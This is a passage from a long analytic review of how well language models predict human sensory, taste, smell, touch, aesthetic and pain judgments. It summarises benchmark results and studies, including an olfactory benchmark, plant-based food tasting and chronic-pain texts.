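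No model scored above .37, compared with an estimated agreement of .97 between two groups of people. The models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. More capable models did not do better. Llama 3.1 70B and the small Qwen3 8B scored highest, at about .37, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about .26. The models' profiles resembled one another much more than they resembled people's. In a similar experiment with 236 other abstract words and different categories, the best model scored .36, compared with .91 for people.

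The gap is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The 293 nouns are English translations from a German study, so the models and the people were responding in different languages. Different coders also handled the people's answers and the models' answers, and in the German study two human coders agreed on only 77% of answers. The figure of .97 does not account for disagreement between coders. But when the researchers recoded three models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only about .01. The other experiment did not use translations from German, so translation cannot explain the gap there.

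The gap is also large for concrete words, although Chlapanis and colleagues regard it as specific to abstract concepts. Their figures for concrete words are better, from .29 to .53, but the human figure is above .90.

Many decisions resemble the listing task more than the rating task. People usually decide whether to walk up a hill without being reminded to consider how tired they will be, so a model that leaves out tiredness unless asked about it could predict their choice wrongly. The listing experiments didn't involve choices, so they only suggest this possibility.

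### Missing from text, or not brought out?

If models rate a word's relation to touch badly, the information may be missing from their training text, or it may be there but not reflected in their answers. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small program to predict all 11 Lancaster ratings from plain word embeddings, which are learned from text alone, and tested it on words it had not seen. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its average squared error was .016 or .017, depending on the type of embedding, against .028 for a program that always guessed the average rating. Simple statistics about which words occur together are therefore enough to remove over a third of the error.

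Gupta and colleagues found the lowest errors for taste and smell and conclude that word statistics capture these senses well. That conclusion is doubtful, because most words are rated near zero on both scales, so a program that guesses near zero will seldom be far off.

Chlapanis and colleagues analyzed two Gemma models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features. For most of the 14 scales, they found a feature whose strength correlated at .6 to .8 with people's ratings. These included sensory scales on which the models' own ratings were poor. Some of that agreement will be luck, because they picked the best match from many candidates, but it suggests that a model can contain sensory information that its ratings don't reflect.

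The best evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words on all 11 Lancaster scales (25,938 examples) and tested it on 1,572 other words. The correlation between the model's arrangement of the words and people's rose from .19 to .72. For touch, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from .32 to .83. Taste improved least, from .36 to .56, which the researchers attributed to human taste ratings clustering near zero.

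The improvement carried over to other languages and scales. When Wu and colleagues tuned a version on Dutch ratings, its arrangement of English words had a correlation of .58 with the human arrangement. The version tuned on English ratings reached .64 on Dutch words, up from .13. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses and included no examples about movement, but training on them also improved the model's arrangement of words by body part, from .11 to a still low .35.

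The fine-tuning examples did not include ratings of the test words. Before tuning, the model gave "shouter" similar ratings on most scales. Afterwards, its ratings peaked for hearing and the mouth, as people's do. The model must already have had the information that shouting is loud and involves the mouth, and tuning apparently taught it to turn such information into ratings. However, it is hard to rule out that tuning helped the model recall ratings it had already seen, since the Lancaster table is public, or that the information came from images, since GPT-4o-mini was also trained on them.

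Even the wording of the question can make a large difference. In Wu's study, GPT-4o-mini's vision ratings before tuning had a correlation of −.08 with people's ratings. Lee's group gave the same version of the model the full instructions written for human raters, averaged ten answers per word, and found a correlation of .33. The two studies used different words, but the low correlation in Wu's study probably doesn't mean the model lacks information about what people can see, since it can describe a sunset.

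Training on questions about perception largely failed to transfer to ratings. Wu and colleagues tuned another copy of GPT-4o-mini on 800 multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, and then asked it for ratings. It did no better than the untuned model on five of the 11 scales, and its correlation for touch rose only to .53. The researchers conclude that the form of the task matters, not just exposure to human judgments. But the English rating set has about 30 times as many examples, which may explain some of the difference. Wu and colleagues don't report testing whether tuning on ratings improves answers to the questions.

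Most of this evidence suggests that models contain information about how strongly words relate to the senses that their ratings don't fully reflect. It also suggests that fine-tuning on ratings has narrow effects. It makes a model better at giving ratings, but may not make its choices more human-like.

### Whether images help

Xu and colleagues argue that learning from images brings models closer to people. They measured how strongly each of the 18 scales is associated with vision in the human ratings. The association was .69 for imageability and .62 for concreteness, but only .01 for taste. GPT-4, which had learned from images, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales where this association was strongest. The strength of the association explained 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini compared with PaLM, it explained 26%.

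GPT-4 is newer and probably much larger than GPT-3.5, which could explain why it improved mainly on the visual scales. Xu and colleagues attribute this uneven improvement to images, and they can reply that greater size should help on every scale. The Llama results in *The Grounding Gap* weaken that reply, because they show that a larger model trained only on text can improve in the same uneven way. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised Llama 3.1's sensory correlation from −.16 to .73 but barely changed its correlation for emotion, morality and thought (.74 to .75). There was also little room to improve on valence, where GPT-3.5 had already reached .90.

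Comparisons between more similar models mostly find little benefit from images. Qwen3-VL 8B, a version of Qwen3 for text and images, had a sensory correlation of .30, against .81 for the text-only model of the same size. GPT-4o handles more kinds of input than GPT-4 but did much worse on vision in Lee's data (.44 against .69). *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* compared four image-trained models with the text models they were built on. On its multiple-choice questions about perception, the image-trained models scored 2.32 percentage points higher on average. The best model in the study scored 69%, and people scored 86%. Showing GPT-4 the colours didn't improve its similarity judgments in Kawakita's experiment.

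Brain recordings, however, provide some evidence that training on images helps. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) reports that image-trained models tend to match brain activity better than their text-only counterparts, even when given no picture. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of models using recordings from 52 people who read 148 sentences. It found no overall difference in how well the models predicted brain activity, but in two of the pairs the image-trained model gained an advantage as the sentences became more visual. The effect was small, with visual content explaining 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences.

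Images may well help models a little with visual language, but the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is poor evidence for this. None of these studies suggests that images make up for never having tasted or lifted anything.

### Relating a word to taste and judging how it tastes

Almost all of these scales measure association, so "honey" and "sour milk" should both get high ratings for taste. Even the scale labelled "morality" in two of the 2026 studies measures only how strongly someone relates a word to morality or rules, so "honesty" and "murder" could both score high. "Stroll" and "marathon" both involve the legs, but the scale for feet and legs doesn't measure how exhausting each is.

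Of the 18 scales that Xu and colleagues used, only valence measures whether something is good or bad. Valence and arousal are also the only two scales on which all four models agreed with people better than people agreed with one another. The contrast between valence and the sensory scales is therefore also a contrast between evaluating something and associating it with a sense. A model that does badly on the taste scale might still predict which foods people like, because reviewers are more likely to call a food "delicious" or "disgusting" than to write that it is experienced by tasting. And GPT-4o's nearly perfect 4.49 for "lemon" would be just as accurate if lemons had a different flavor, because the scale does not measure what things taste like.

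## Taste and smell

Predicting what a thing smells or tastes like, or whether people will enjoy it, is probably harder than rating how strongly its name relates to smell. Three numbers can specify a colour on a screen because the eye has three types of colour receptor. Taste is only a little more complicated, with receptors for five basic tastes (*A systematic review of data and models for predicting food flavor*). Smell involves around 400 working receptor genes (*Decoding odor responses*). Each receptor responds to many molecules and each molecule can activate several receptors, so a smell depends on the pattern of activity across many receptors.

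Chemistry doesn't provide a simple scale either. *Hierarchies of smell* notes that molecules with similar structures can smell very different, while unrelated ones can smell almost identical. Adding one carbon atom and its hydrogens may leave a smell unchanged or remove it. One form of carvone smells of spearmint, and its mirror image smells of caraway.

English also has few words for smells, unlike Jahai, and people differ in which smells they like. *Olfactory Perception in Relation to the Physicochemical Odor Space* reports striking differences between individuals, even for flowery odours that people tended to find pleasant.

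### A thousand questions about smell

Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, tested 21 model configurations from six providers. Some configurations were the same model allowed different amounts of reasoning. The 1,010 questions identified molecules in writing, and their answers came from existing research on smell. The table compares the best configuration overall with the worst, an older open model.

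| Task | Questions | Chance | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the molecule smell at all? | 175 | 50% | 83.4% | 92.0% |
| Main description, from four words | 175 | 25% | 60.6% | 77.7% |
| Which of two is stronger? | 175 | 50% | 68.0% | 74.9% |
| Which of two is more pleasant? | 175 | 50% | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| All fitting words, from 138 | 100 | – | 26.8% | 38.9% |
| How alike are two mixtures? | 100 | 25% | 29.0% | 26.0% |
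| Which receptors respond? | 80 | – | 35.0% | 51.1% |
| Which food has these molecules? | 30 | 25% | 46.7% | 80.0% |

The overall scores, 52.7% for Llama and 64.4% for Claude, are plain averages of the eight rows. They combine knowledge of food chemistry and receptor biology with judgments of smell, so the separate rows are more informative.

Two of the tasks can have several right answers, and their scores are a measure called F1:

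F1 = 2 × correct choices / (choices made + right answers)

For example, the right words for the molecule 2,3-dimethylpentanal were "ethereal" and "green". Gemini 2.5 Pro chose ten words, of which only "green" was correct, so its F1 was 2 / 12, or .17. Listing everything that might apply lowers a model's score.

Only the pleasantness task requires an evaluative judgment. All the configurations scored between 70% and 75% on it, and Llama did almost as well as Claude, with 126 correct pairs against 130. More capable models were much better at recognising a food from its molecules but hardly better at predicting which molecule people would prefer. Written sources may contain limited information about how pleasant individual molecules are. Noise in the human ratings may also lower the scores. Makri and colleagues limited this problem by using pairs whose average ratings differed by at least 10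 points out of 100, but they don't report a human ceiling.

The models also made many of the same mistakes. All configurations were right on the same 104 of the 175 pairs and wrong on the same 25, which make up about half of a typical configuration's errors. Independent guessing would almost never produce this much overlap. The models probably learned similar associations from similar text, and these associations are wrong for some molecules. For example, people rated the strength of hexan-2-one's smell at 72.4 and pyrazine's at 20.8, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and o3 all rated pyrazine much stronger than hexan-2-one, giving pyrazine 70 to 95.

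The models' numerical ratings correlated with people's at up to about .60 for pleasantness, .55 for strength and .35 for the similarity of mixtures. This fits the earlier suggestion that English records people's verdicts on smells better than the smells themselves, although mixtures are also harder to judge than single molecules, which may explain part of the gap. Some ratings were also poorly calibrated. People rated the pleasantness of 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde at 29.7 and ethyl hexanoate at 79.2. GPT-5 Pro put them in the right order but gave 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde 55, which is on the pleasant side of the scale.

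### Names and structural formulas

Makri and colleagues asked every question in two forms, one with the molecules' common names and one with SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of characters. Ethyl hexanoate, for instance, becomes CCCCCC(=O)OCC. Every configuration scored higher with names, by an average of about 7 percentage points, with gaps ranging from 2.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.9 for Llama. The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on what people have written near a molecule's name, and less on working out the smell from its structure.

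"Spicy" was a correct answer for nine molecules, but 11 of the 21 configurations never chose it for any of them. In the two successes the researchers examined, the compound's name led the model to a better-known related compound with a cumin-like smell.

One weakness of the test is that a chemical name like "ethyl hexanoate" also describes the structure. Another is that a weak model may simply be bad at reading SMILES formulas. The strongest models kept more than 90% of their score when given formulas, and correlations with human ratings were similar for names and formulas, but these models could have converted the formulas to names and then recalled what people say about them. So the test shows clearly that models like Llama depend on names, but it does not show how the strongest models reach their answers. Giving a model more room to reason added about two points at most, which suggests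 that recall matters more than reasoning here.

The researchers also translated the task with 138 words into 21 languages. Models did best in English, but pooling their answers across languages improved the results. For DeepSeek, the probability that a right word received more votes than a wrong one was .78 with the best language family and .83 with all 21 languages. Some of that gain may come from having more answers to average. The word lists were translated from English, so they left out smell words that exist only in other languages.

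### Mixtures that smell alike

The models did worst at comparing mixtures of two to ten molecules. They had to label each pair of mixtures strongly similar, slightly similar, slightly dissimilar or strongly dissimilar, and the 100 pairs were evenly divided among the four labels. On the 50 pairs that people found similar, no configuration scored above 22%, which is less than the 25% expected from random guessing.

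The models' written reasoning shows that they erred by listing the molecules two mixtures had in common and treating a short list as a sign that the mixtures smelled different. Accuracy was about 85% for strongly similar mixtures that shared nine molecules, but close to zero for similar mixtures that shared two or fewer. Of the 25 pairs that people found strongly similar, 9 had no molecules in common. In one of these pairs, one blend contained toluene and 2-ethylpyrazine, and the other contained benzaldehyde and methyl 2-aminobenzoate. On a scale of difference from 0 to 1, people rated the pair .37, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered .85 and GPT-5 Pro .80.

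Comparing ingredients is a sensible way to judge two recipes, and writers usually describe blends by their ingredients. Hardly anyone has written about how these laboratory mixtures smell as a whole. Poor calibration also explains part of the failure, because a model that overestimates every difference will choose the wrong labels even if it ranks the pairs fairly well. The best correlation was .35, so the numbers did contain some information about the order of the pairs.

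### Models trained on molecules

POMMix, a specialised program that combines information about the structure of each molecule in a mixture, reached a correlation of .779 with human ratings of how similar mixtures smell. This is more than twice the best result for a language model, though the two results may come from different pairs of mixtures. POMMix has no sense of smell either. Its advantage is that its developers trained it on molecules together with human judgments of them.

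POMMix builds on the principal odour map, which Brian Lee's team published in 2023. The map comes from a graph neural network, a program that treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. *Paint by Odor* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the map's source data as nearly 5,000 molecules labelled with 138 odour words. Lee's team then tested the program on 400 further molecules, comparing its descriptions with those of a human panel. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program's descriptions were closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's were.

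The map also captures more than how people describe smells. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* used it to predict how receptors, nerve cells and whole animals respond to odours, in species including mosquitoes and mice, and its predictions were better than those from standard chemical descriptions of the molecules. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* found that odour maps built by different methods share much of their structure, and that one method's map could predict the principal odour map with a correlation of .85.

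A machine can therefore learn a good deal about how molecules smell without smelling anything, using labels that are ordinary words such as "green" and "fruity". General language models don't have enough examples of molecules paired with these labels, because somebody has to smell a molecule before anyone can label it. Specialised models are short of data too. The best one in *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR* had an average F1 of only .52, and the paper names the small labelled datasets as one of the difficulties. The gap between general and specialised models also varies by task, and the best language models came close to specialised ones on strength of smell.

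Matching the median panellist is a much lower standard than reaching the human ceiling. An older project, *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose*, met a similar standard with chemical sensors. Its program predicted the pleasantness of new odours about as accurately as a new human smeller could, and the predictions held for both Israelis and Ethiopians.

### Guessing a scent or a fabric from a description

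In *Sniff AI*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 40 people sniff scents and describe them without naming them. A program turned each description into an embedding, compared it with embeddings of catalogue entries for 20 scents, and guessed the closest. It identified the scent in 22 of 80 rounds (27.5%), with up to three guesses per round.

The researchers give no chance level, but three different random guesses among 20 scents would succeed 15% of the time. The program's first guess was right in 9 rounds (11%), compared with 5% by chance. So the program did roughly twice as well as guessing. In a second task, people compared the scent with a reference scent, and the program had five guesses. It succeeded 37.5% of the time, but the chance level was also higher, at about 25%, so the program's lead over chance was no larger than before.

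Success varied widely between scents. In the first task, the program identified lemon in all four rounds that used it, but never identified rose, jasmine or rosemary. It guessed peppermint 30 times. When one person described a fresh, green plant that a cook might put in a stew or with chicken, the program guessed eucalyptus instead of rosemary.

Most readers would probably have guessed rosemary, and the fact that people cook with it surely appears in text. The method may be at fault, because the catalogue entry for rosemary included the plant's Latin name and the fact that the scent came from its essential oil, but not its use in cooking. A chat model that could reason about the description might have done better. Of the 40 people, 19 reported difficulty putting the smells into words, and without human guessers for comparison, it is unclear how much information the descriptions contained.

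When the researchers had chat models describe the same scents, the models' descriptions were far from people's, except for lemon. People used words like "fresh" and "strong", while the models more often used perfume sellers' words, such as "undertone" and "hint". Yu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's descriptions of 20 household odours were broader than people's but somewhat stereotyped.

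Zhong, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *TouchAI*, ran a similar test with fabrics. Forty people felt two fabrics inside a box and described how one differed from the other. The program had five guesses among 20 fabrics and was right 22.5% of the time, slightly below the 23.7% the researchers calculated for random guessing. It always identified silk satin and never denim. Its similarity scores for the fabrics correlated at .44 with people's ratings, partly because it grouped fabrics by material, whereas people found silk satin and a light viscose fabric almost identical to the touch.

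The researchers suspect that people seldom write about how fabrics feel. In a collection of Wikipedia articles, colour words made up 0.15% of the text, while words from the fabrics' names made up only 0.0033%. This fits the idea that the amount of text matters, but the study didn't test whether more text would help. Writers also tend to mention the softness of silk but leave out the stiffness of denim, which everyone already knows about.

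### Predicting how food tastes

The taste result of .54 in Marjieh's study was based on how often people confuse ten simple flavours. Thomas and colleagues used real foods, with more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based products such as burgers, cheeses and milks, each rated by at least 100 people. The models had to predict which of two products in the same category tasters would find more similar to the animal version. This similarity is an important influence on how much people like such products, but someone who dislikes bacon might prefer the less convincing imitation.

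Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly for 60.7% of the 935 pairs from the ingredients alone, and for 65.4% when it also had a photograph. The median taster agreed with the rest of the panel on 65.0% of pairs. The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 82.5%, based on how well two halves of the panel agreed. Gemini's accuracy was about a third of the way from chance (50%) to that ceiling with ingredients alone, and nearly halfway with the photograph.

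The comparison with the median taster probably favors the models slightly, because Gemini's score covers all the pairs in each category, while each person tasted only some of the products. Combining Gemini with a program trained on the panel's ratings raised the score to 68.3% on all pairs, but to only 66.1% on the pairs that individual tasters had judged.

Gemini might have recognised famous products and recalled their reviews. It identified a specific product in its reasoning for about an eighth of the pairs, but its accuracy on those pairs was not reliably higher. Telling it to ignore brands changed accuracy by half a percentage point. These checks can't rule out that recognising a product influenced its answers without appearing in its written reasoning.

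Thomas and colleagues compared three programs that classify single molecules as sweet, bitter, sour, umami or undefined, with accuracies from 84% to 90%. Using a more accurate program made no reliable difference to how well a larger system ranked the foods. A burger's taste also depends on its texture and on how its ingredients combine, which neither an ingredient list nor a set of molecules captures well.

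Models can also get the size of ratings wrong. *FoodSense* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of taste, smell, texture and sound for photographs of food. People's taste ratings averaged 3.88, with a standard deviation of .50 between pictures. InternVL2.5, a general model, averaged 4.49 with a standard deviation of only .08, so it gave almost every picture the same high rating. This could be because people mostly post and write about food they enjoyed, but these numbers can't establish the cause.

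### The shared and private parts of liking

So far, the models have been predicting averages. A person's rating of a food can be split into parts:

rating = the average for that food + the person's own taste + noise

The first part is shared and the second is private. A model that knows nothing about the person has to give everyone the same prediction, and its average squared error for a food is then

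(prediction − average)² + variance between people's ratings

The first term disappears if the model predicts the average exactly. The second stays the same whatever the model predicts.

Suppose four people rate a spicy soup 9, 8, 3 and 2, and all of them rate a mild soup 5. The averages are 5.5 and 5. A perfect predictor of averages ranks the spicy soup higher, which is wrong for half of them. Its average squared error for the spicy soup is 9.25, the lowest possible for any single prediction.

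In TasteBench, two tasters put a pair of products in the same order only 54.7% of the time, barely more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was .077. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rating, about 8% of the variance is shared and 92% is individual taste and noise. A perfect predictor of the average would then correlate at about .28 with one taster's ratings and about .94 with the average of 100 tasters.

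These figures come from judgments of how closely products resemble the animal version, and each comparison included only products of the same kind, so they don't apply to human taste in general. People would agree far more when comparing fresh milk with sour milk than when comparing two brands of oat milk. Separating the 92% into private taste and noise would also require the same people to taste the same products again.

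The pattern is similar for visual beauty. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) compared 511 people's ratings of 347 photographs with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A person's ratings were closer to the models' ratings than to another person's, and closest to the human average. The models had learned something about average taste, although they rated the pictures about 1.3 points too high on a nine-point scale. A model can therefore predict a stranger's taste better than another person's ratings do, without any information about that stranger.

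In the same study, people tended to report stronger sensations in the upper abdomen when they looked at more beautiful pictures. The models didn't reproduce this link, and most of them associated beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. This is weak evidence for Abe and colleagues' suggestion that text conveys little about the inside of the body, though the suggestion may be true. People reported sensations by clicking on a picture of a body, while the models gave numbers for seven named parts. Developers have also trained some models to avoid implying that they have a body. Even without the link, the models followed the average beauty ratings fairly well.

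A model that had information about a person could predict some of the ways their judgments differ from other people's, but basic demographic facts would probably not be enough. In *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, 909 people in 16 regions rated odours on 12 scales, including pleasantness and strength. Region explained 9.6% of the variance in people's rating profiles, age 1.1% and gender 0.3%. The study concludes that people perceive odours quite similarly around the world. People within the same region could still differ greatly in which smells they like.

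A person's history with an odour may be more useful. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* studied Hadza, Pakistani, Dani and Scottish participants and found that familiarity with an odour explained 13.5% of the variance in how pleasant they rated it. This link varied in strength between cultures and between odours, so a model would need data on both what a person is used to smelling and how much that matters for the given odour and culture.

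## Pain and bodily effort

It matters whose pain a model has to predict, because people can't feel each other's backaches the way they can taste the same burger. Suppose a woman writes that she has shut her finger in a car door. Recognising that this hurts is easiest. Estimating how much it hurts people on average is harder, and estimating how much it hurts her right now is harder still. The same is true of effort. A model may correctly classify climbing six flights of stairs as tiring but misjudge how tiring most people find it, or how tiring it is today for a man with flu.

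### Recognising pain in a sentence

Very simple programs can do the first task fairly well. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used simple word embeddings, which give "sharp" the same list of numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". The test sentences came from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue et al., 2026), which looked for a representation of pain inside language models. Half of the 200 sentences in the main set described something painful, such as a knife slicing into a finger. The other half were controls that described fear, other negative emotions, bad events in the world, neutral situations or bodily sensations that don't hurt.

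Barenholtz averaged the lists for all the words in a sentence, which discards the word order. After removing the main ways in which the controls differed from one another, Barenholtz subtracted the average for the controls from the average for the pain sentences. The result was a "pain direction", much like the direction for moral goodness that Cho and colleagues computed. A new sentence's score is its position along that direction.

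The measure of success, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives .5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | Main sentences | More formulaic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Counting keywords | .73 | .67 |
| Word embeddings | .85–.88 | .77–.80 |
| 25 language models | .91–1.00 | .85–.94 |

The language models' figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the best of a model's many layers. Even so, the embeddings close about half the gap between keyword counts and language models. A system evidently needs neither a body nor a large model to recognise that a described event hurts, because the words people use for painful events tend to occur near one another in text.

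The embeddings were worse at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of only .66 to .71, whereas all 25 language models separated the two. The embeddings were probably detecting intensity in part, not just pain. Only 20 of the 100 pain sentences in the main set were about physical pain. The rest covered psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, so the result is not specific to injuries.

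Much of the pain direction may simply represent unpleasantness. When Tagliabue and colleagues built it by comparing pain sentences with neutral ones, its cosine was .58 with the fear direction and .77 with the negative emotion direction. Barenholtz found the same pattern in word embeddings. This fits the high correlations for valence in earlier sections, since recognizing that something is bad is most of what a program needs to identify pain. The test also doesn't measure degrees of pain, so a paper cut and a crushed hand both simply count as pain.

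Whether models feel pain is a separate question from whether they can judge human pain. A doctor can estimate a patient's pain without sharing it, and a model that did feel pain could still be wrong about how much a burn hurts a person. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had models play for points in a game where some options carried a stated penalty of pain or reward of pleasure. Four models gave up points in at least one version of the game once the stated pain or pleasure was intense enough. The game tested the models' own choices, not their ability to predict what people would choose.

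### How much it hurts on average

The second task has had little direct testing. A good test would collect a few hundred descriptions of injuries, illnesses and medical procedures, ask people who had been through them to rate the pain, and compare the average ratings with a model's. No published study seems to have done this.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models descriptions of patients with conditions such as a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone or a migraine. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. The descriptions included behaviour, such as pacing or lying still in a dark room, but not the patient's own pain rating. Changing the patient's race or sex made almost no difference to the models' pain ratings.

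Changing the model or its settings mattered far more. The same reference patient received the high dose of an opioid painkiller in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. A dose is a treatment decision, not a pain rating, and the configurations also differed in software and prompt format. But models that disagree this much can't all match the typical doctor. The audit compared patients with one another rather than models with people, so it doesn't show which model came closest.

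Health economists already have human data that would suit such a test. In *Valuing health-related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) asked 996 members of the English public to value described states of health. Each description covers five aspects of health, including pain or discomfort, at one of five levels, so there are 3,125 possible states. In one kind of question, people choose between a longer life in the described state and a shorter one in full health. If someone considers six years in full health as good as ten years with severe pain, the painful state has a value of 0.6.

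Pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, reduced the values most. No one seems to have tested a language model against these values. Such a test would need new data, because the published values may be in the training text. It would also measure described preferences, not how bad the pain is to live with.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models and people on a related question. The researchers showed 2,907 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They then gave GPT-5.4 the same 29,748 choices. The stories varied at random in income, age at death and other details. Some mentioned hardship at work, and some mentioned good health before the final illness.

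A regression estimated how strongly each detail affected the choices. Dividing the effect of hardship by the effect of income shows how much income people would give up to avoid the hardship:

value of avoiding hardship = effect of hardship / effect of income

When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the effect of hardship was 0.87 times the human effect and the effect of income was 1.27 times the human effect. Its value for avoiding hardship, measured relative to income, was therefore 0.87 / 1.27, or about 69% of the human value. When it reasoned first, the effects were 1.56 and 0.89 times the human ones, and the value rose to about 175% of the human value. Neither value differed reliably from the human one, partly because the estimates were imprecise.

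This is moderately good evidence that text contains information about the size of a described hardship and not just its direction. But the hardship here was stress, irregular hours and career setbacks, not physical pain. The sentence about good health is more relevant to pain, and GPT-5.4 responded to it more than four times as strongly as people did, but the human effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the comparison shows little.

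### What a pain rating measures

Predicting one person's pain raises the problem that nobody else can check the answer. Doctors usually ask for a number, with 0 for no pain and the top of the scale for the worst pain imaginable. That upper end depends on what the person has been through. As a simplification, suppose people calculate

rating = 10 × felt pain / worst pain they can imagine

Suppose two people feel the same pain, 30 units on a scale that no instrument can measure, and each rates it from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain they can imagine. One has never had anything worse than a sprained ankle and can imagine at most 40 units, so she rates the pain 7.5. The other has had kidney stones and can imagine 100 units, so the same pain gets a 3. Ratings can still track changes within one person, since a drop from 6 to 3 indicates relief as long as the person's idea of the worst pain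 stays the same.

A model could predict either the pain rating a person will report or the pain they feel, but researchers can only check its predictions of the rating. Even a model that estimated everyone's pain perfectly would get many ratings wrong unless it also had information about how each person uses the scale.

Words can convey some aspects of pain that a number can't. Trott describes the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which Ronald Melzack helped to develop because a single number seemed inadequate. Patients choose words for the quality of their pain as well as its intensity. "Throbbing" conveys little by itself, but grouped with "flickering", "quivering", "pulsing" and "beating", it describes a rhythm. The words in a group also differ in intensity. Their choices can show what kind of pain patients have and some of the order from mild to severe, but they don't provide a unit that means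 the same for everyone. Embeddings also group words by meaning well, so this part of pain language should be relatively easy for a model to learn.

Elaine Scarry is more pessimistic. In *The Body in Pain*, she writes that physical pain "does not simply resist language but actively destroys it", reducing people to the cries they made before they could speak. This is too strong as a general claim, since people with chronic pain can describe it at length, but it is more plausible for extreme pain. If Scarry is right about extreme pain, most writing about it comes from people who are remembering it or watching someone else. Trott thinks the questionnaire does not refute her, because even a good set of words describes only part of the experience.

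### What patients write about their pain

In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain*, Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on texts written in Spanish by 43 people with fibromyalgia, a long-term condition that causes widespread pain. The patients described their pain, how it had changed and how it affected their lives. A psychologist and a physiotherapist had each scored the texts from 0 to 10 for severity (the pain and suffering conveyed) and disability (how far the illness disrupted the writer's life). GPT-4 scored every text ten times at each of two temperature settings.

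The patients had also filled in a standard questionnaire about how fibromyalgia had affected them over the past seven days, so the experts and GPT-4 can both be tested against the same answers.

| | Average severity score | Spread (standard deviation) | Severity: correlation with questionnaire | Disability: correlation with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 7.42 and 7.30 | 1.38 and 1.72 | .41 | .44 |
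| GPT-4, temperature 0 | 8.13 | 1.09 | .36 | .42 |
| GPT-4, temperature 1 | 8.08 | 1.02 | .43 | .49 |

GPT-4 predicted the patients' own answers about as well as the experts did, but neither was very accurate. A correlation of .43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between patients, and with only 43 texts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .15 to .65. The predictions fell short partly because the texts covered years of illness, while the questionnaire covered one week and asked about more than pain.

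GPT-4's scores were too high and too close together, despite an instruction not to inflate them. Its severity scores typically differed from the experts' average for each patient by about 1.2 points, while giving every patient the experts' overall mean would have produced an error of 1.45. Subtracting GPT-4's constant excess of about 0.7 points would cut its error to roughly 0.95. As with the moral ratings, a few human scores would fix much of the problem.

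Some texts may also have made the task easier by including numbers. In the published example, GPT-4 gave a severity of 4 and explained that the patient's pain had fallen from between 8 and 9 to between 3 and 4, ratings that the patient had apparently given.

*Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses* (Lee, You and Dildine, 2026) combined writing with a painful laboratory test. The 91 participants took opioids for chronic pain. The researchers randomly assigned them to write for ten minutes about their worst flare-up, a good day, or anything that came to mind. Participants then held one hand in water at 4°C for up to two minutes and rated the pain. Four models scored each text for catastrophizing, which means dwelling on pain, exaggerating its threat and feeling helpless about it.

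The models' scores correlated at .73 to .86 with those of human readers. But none of them was reliably related to how intense the participants said their pain was before writing, after writing or after the cold water, with all correlations below .17. Evidently, the models could judge a text much as a human reader would without measuring how much pain the writer was in.

These results don't show that models can't detect pain from text, because Lee and colleagues asked the models to score catastrophizing, not pain, and had predicted only a weak link between the two. The randomly assigned topics also hid differences between the writers, because someone told to describe their worst flare-up will produce a grim text even on a good day. Topic explained about 54% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's scores but only 16% in Gemini's (calculated from the published results). Gemini was also the only model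 whose scores were reliably related to how unpleasant participants found their pain after writing, or to how much they catastrophized about the cold water. Those correlations were only .23 and .22, and with so many comparisons, both could be due to chance.

### How well human readers and clinicians do

A model that misjudges a patient's pain may still do as well as anyone could from the same text. The experts' correlations of .41 and .44 in the fibromyalgia study are therefore a fairer standard than perfect agreement with the patient.

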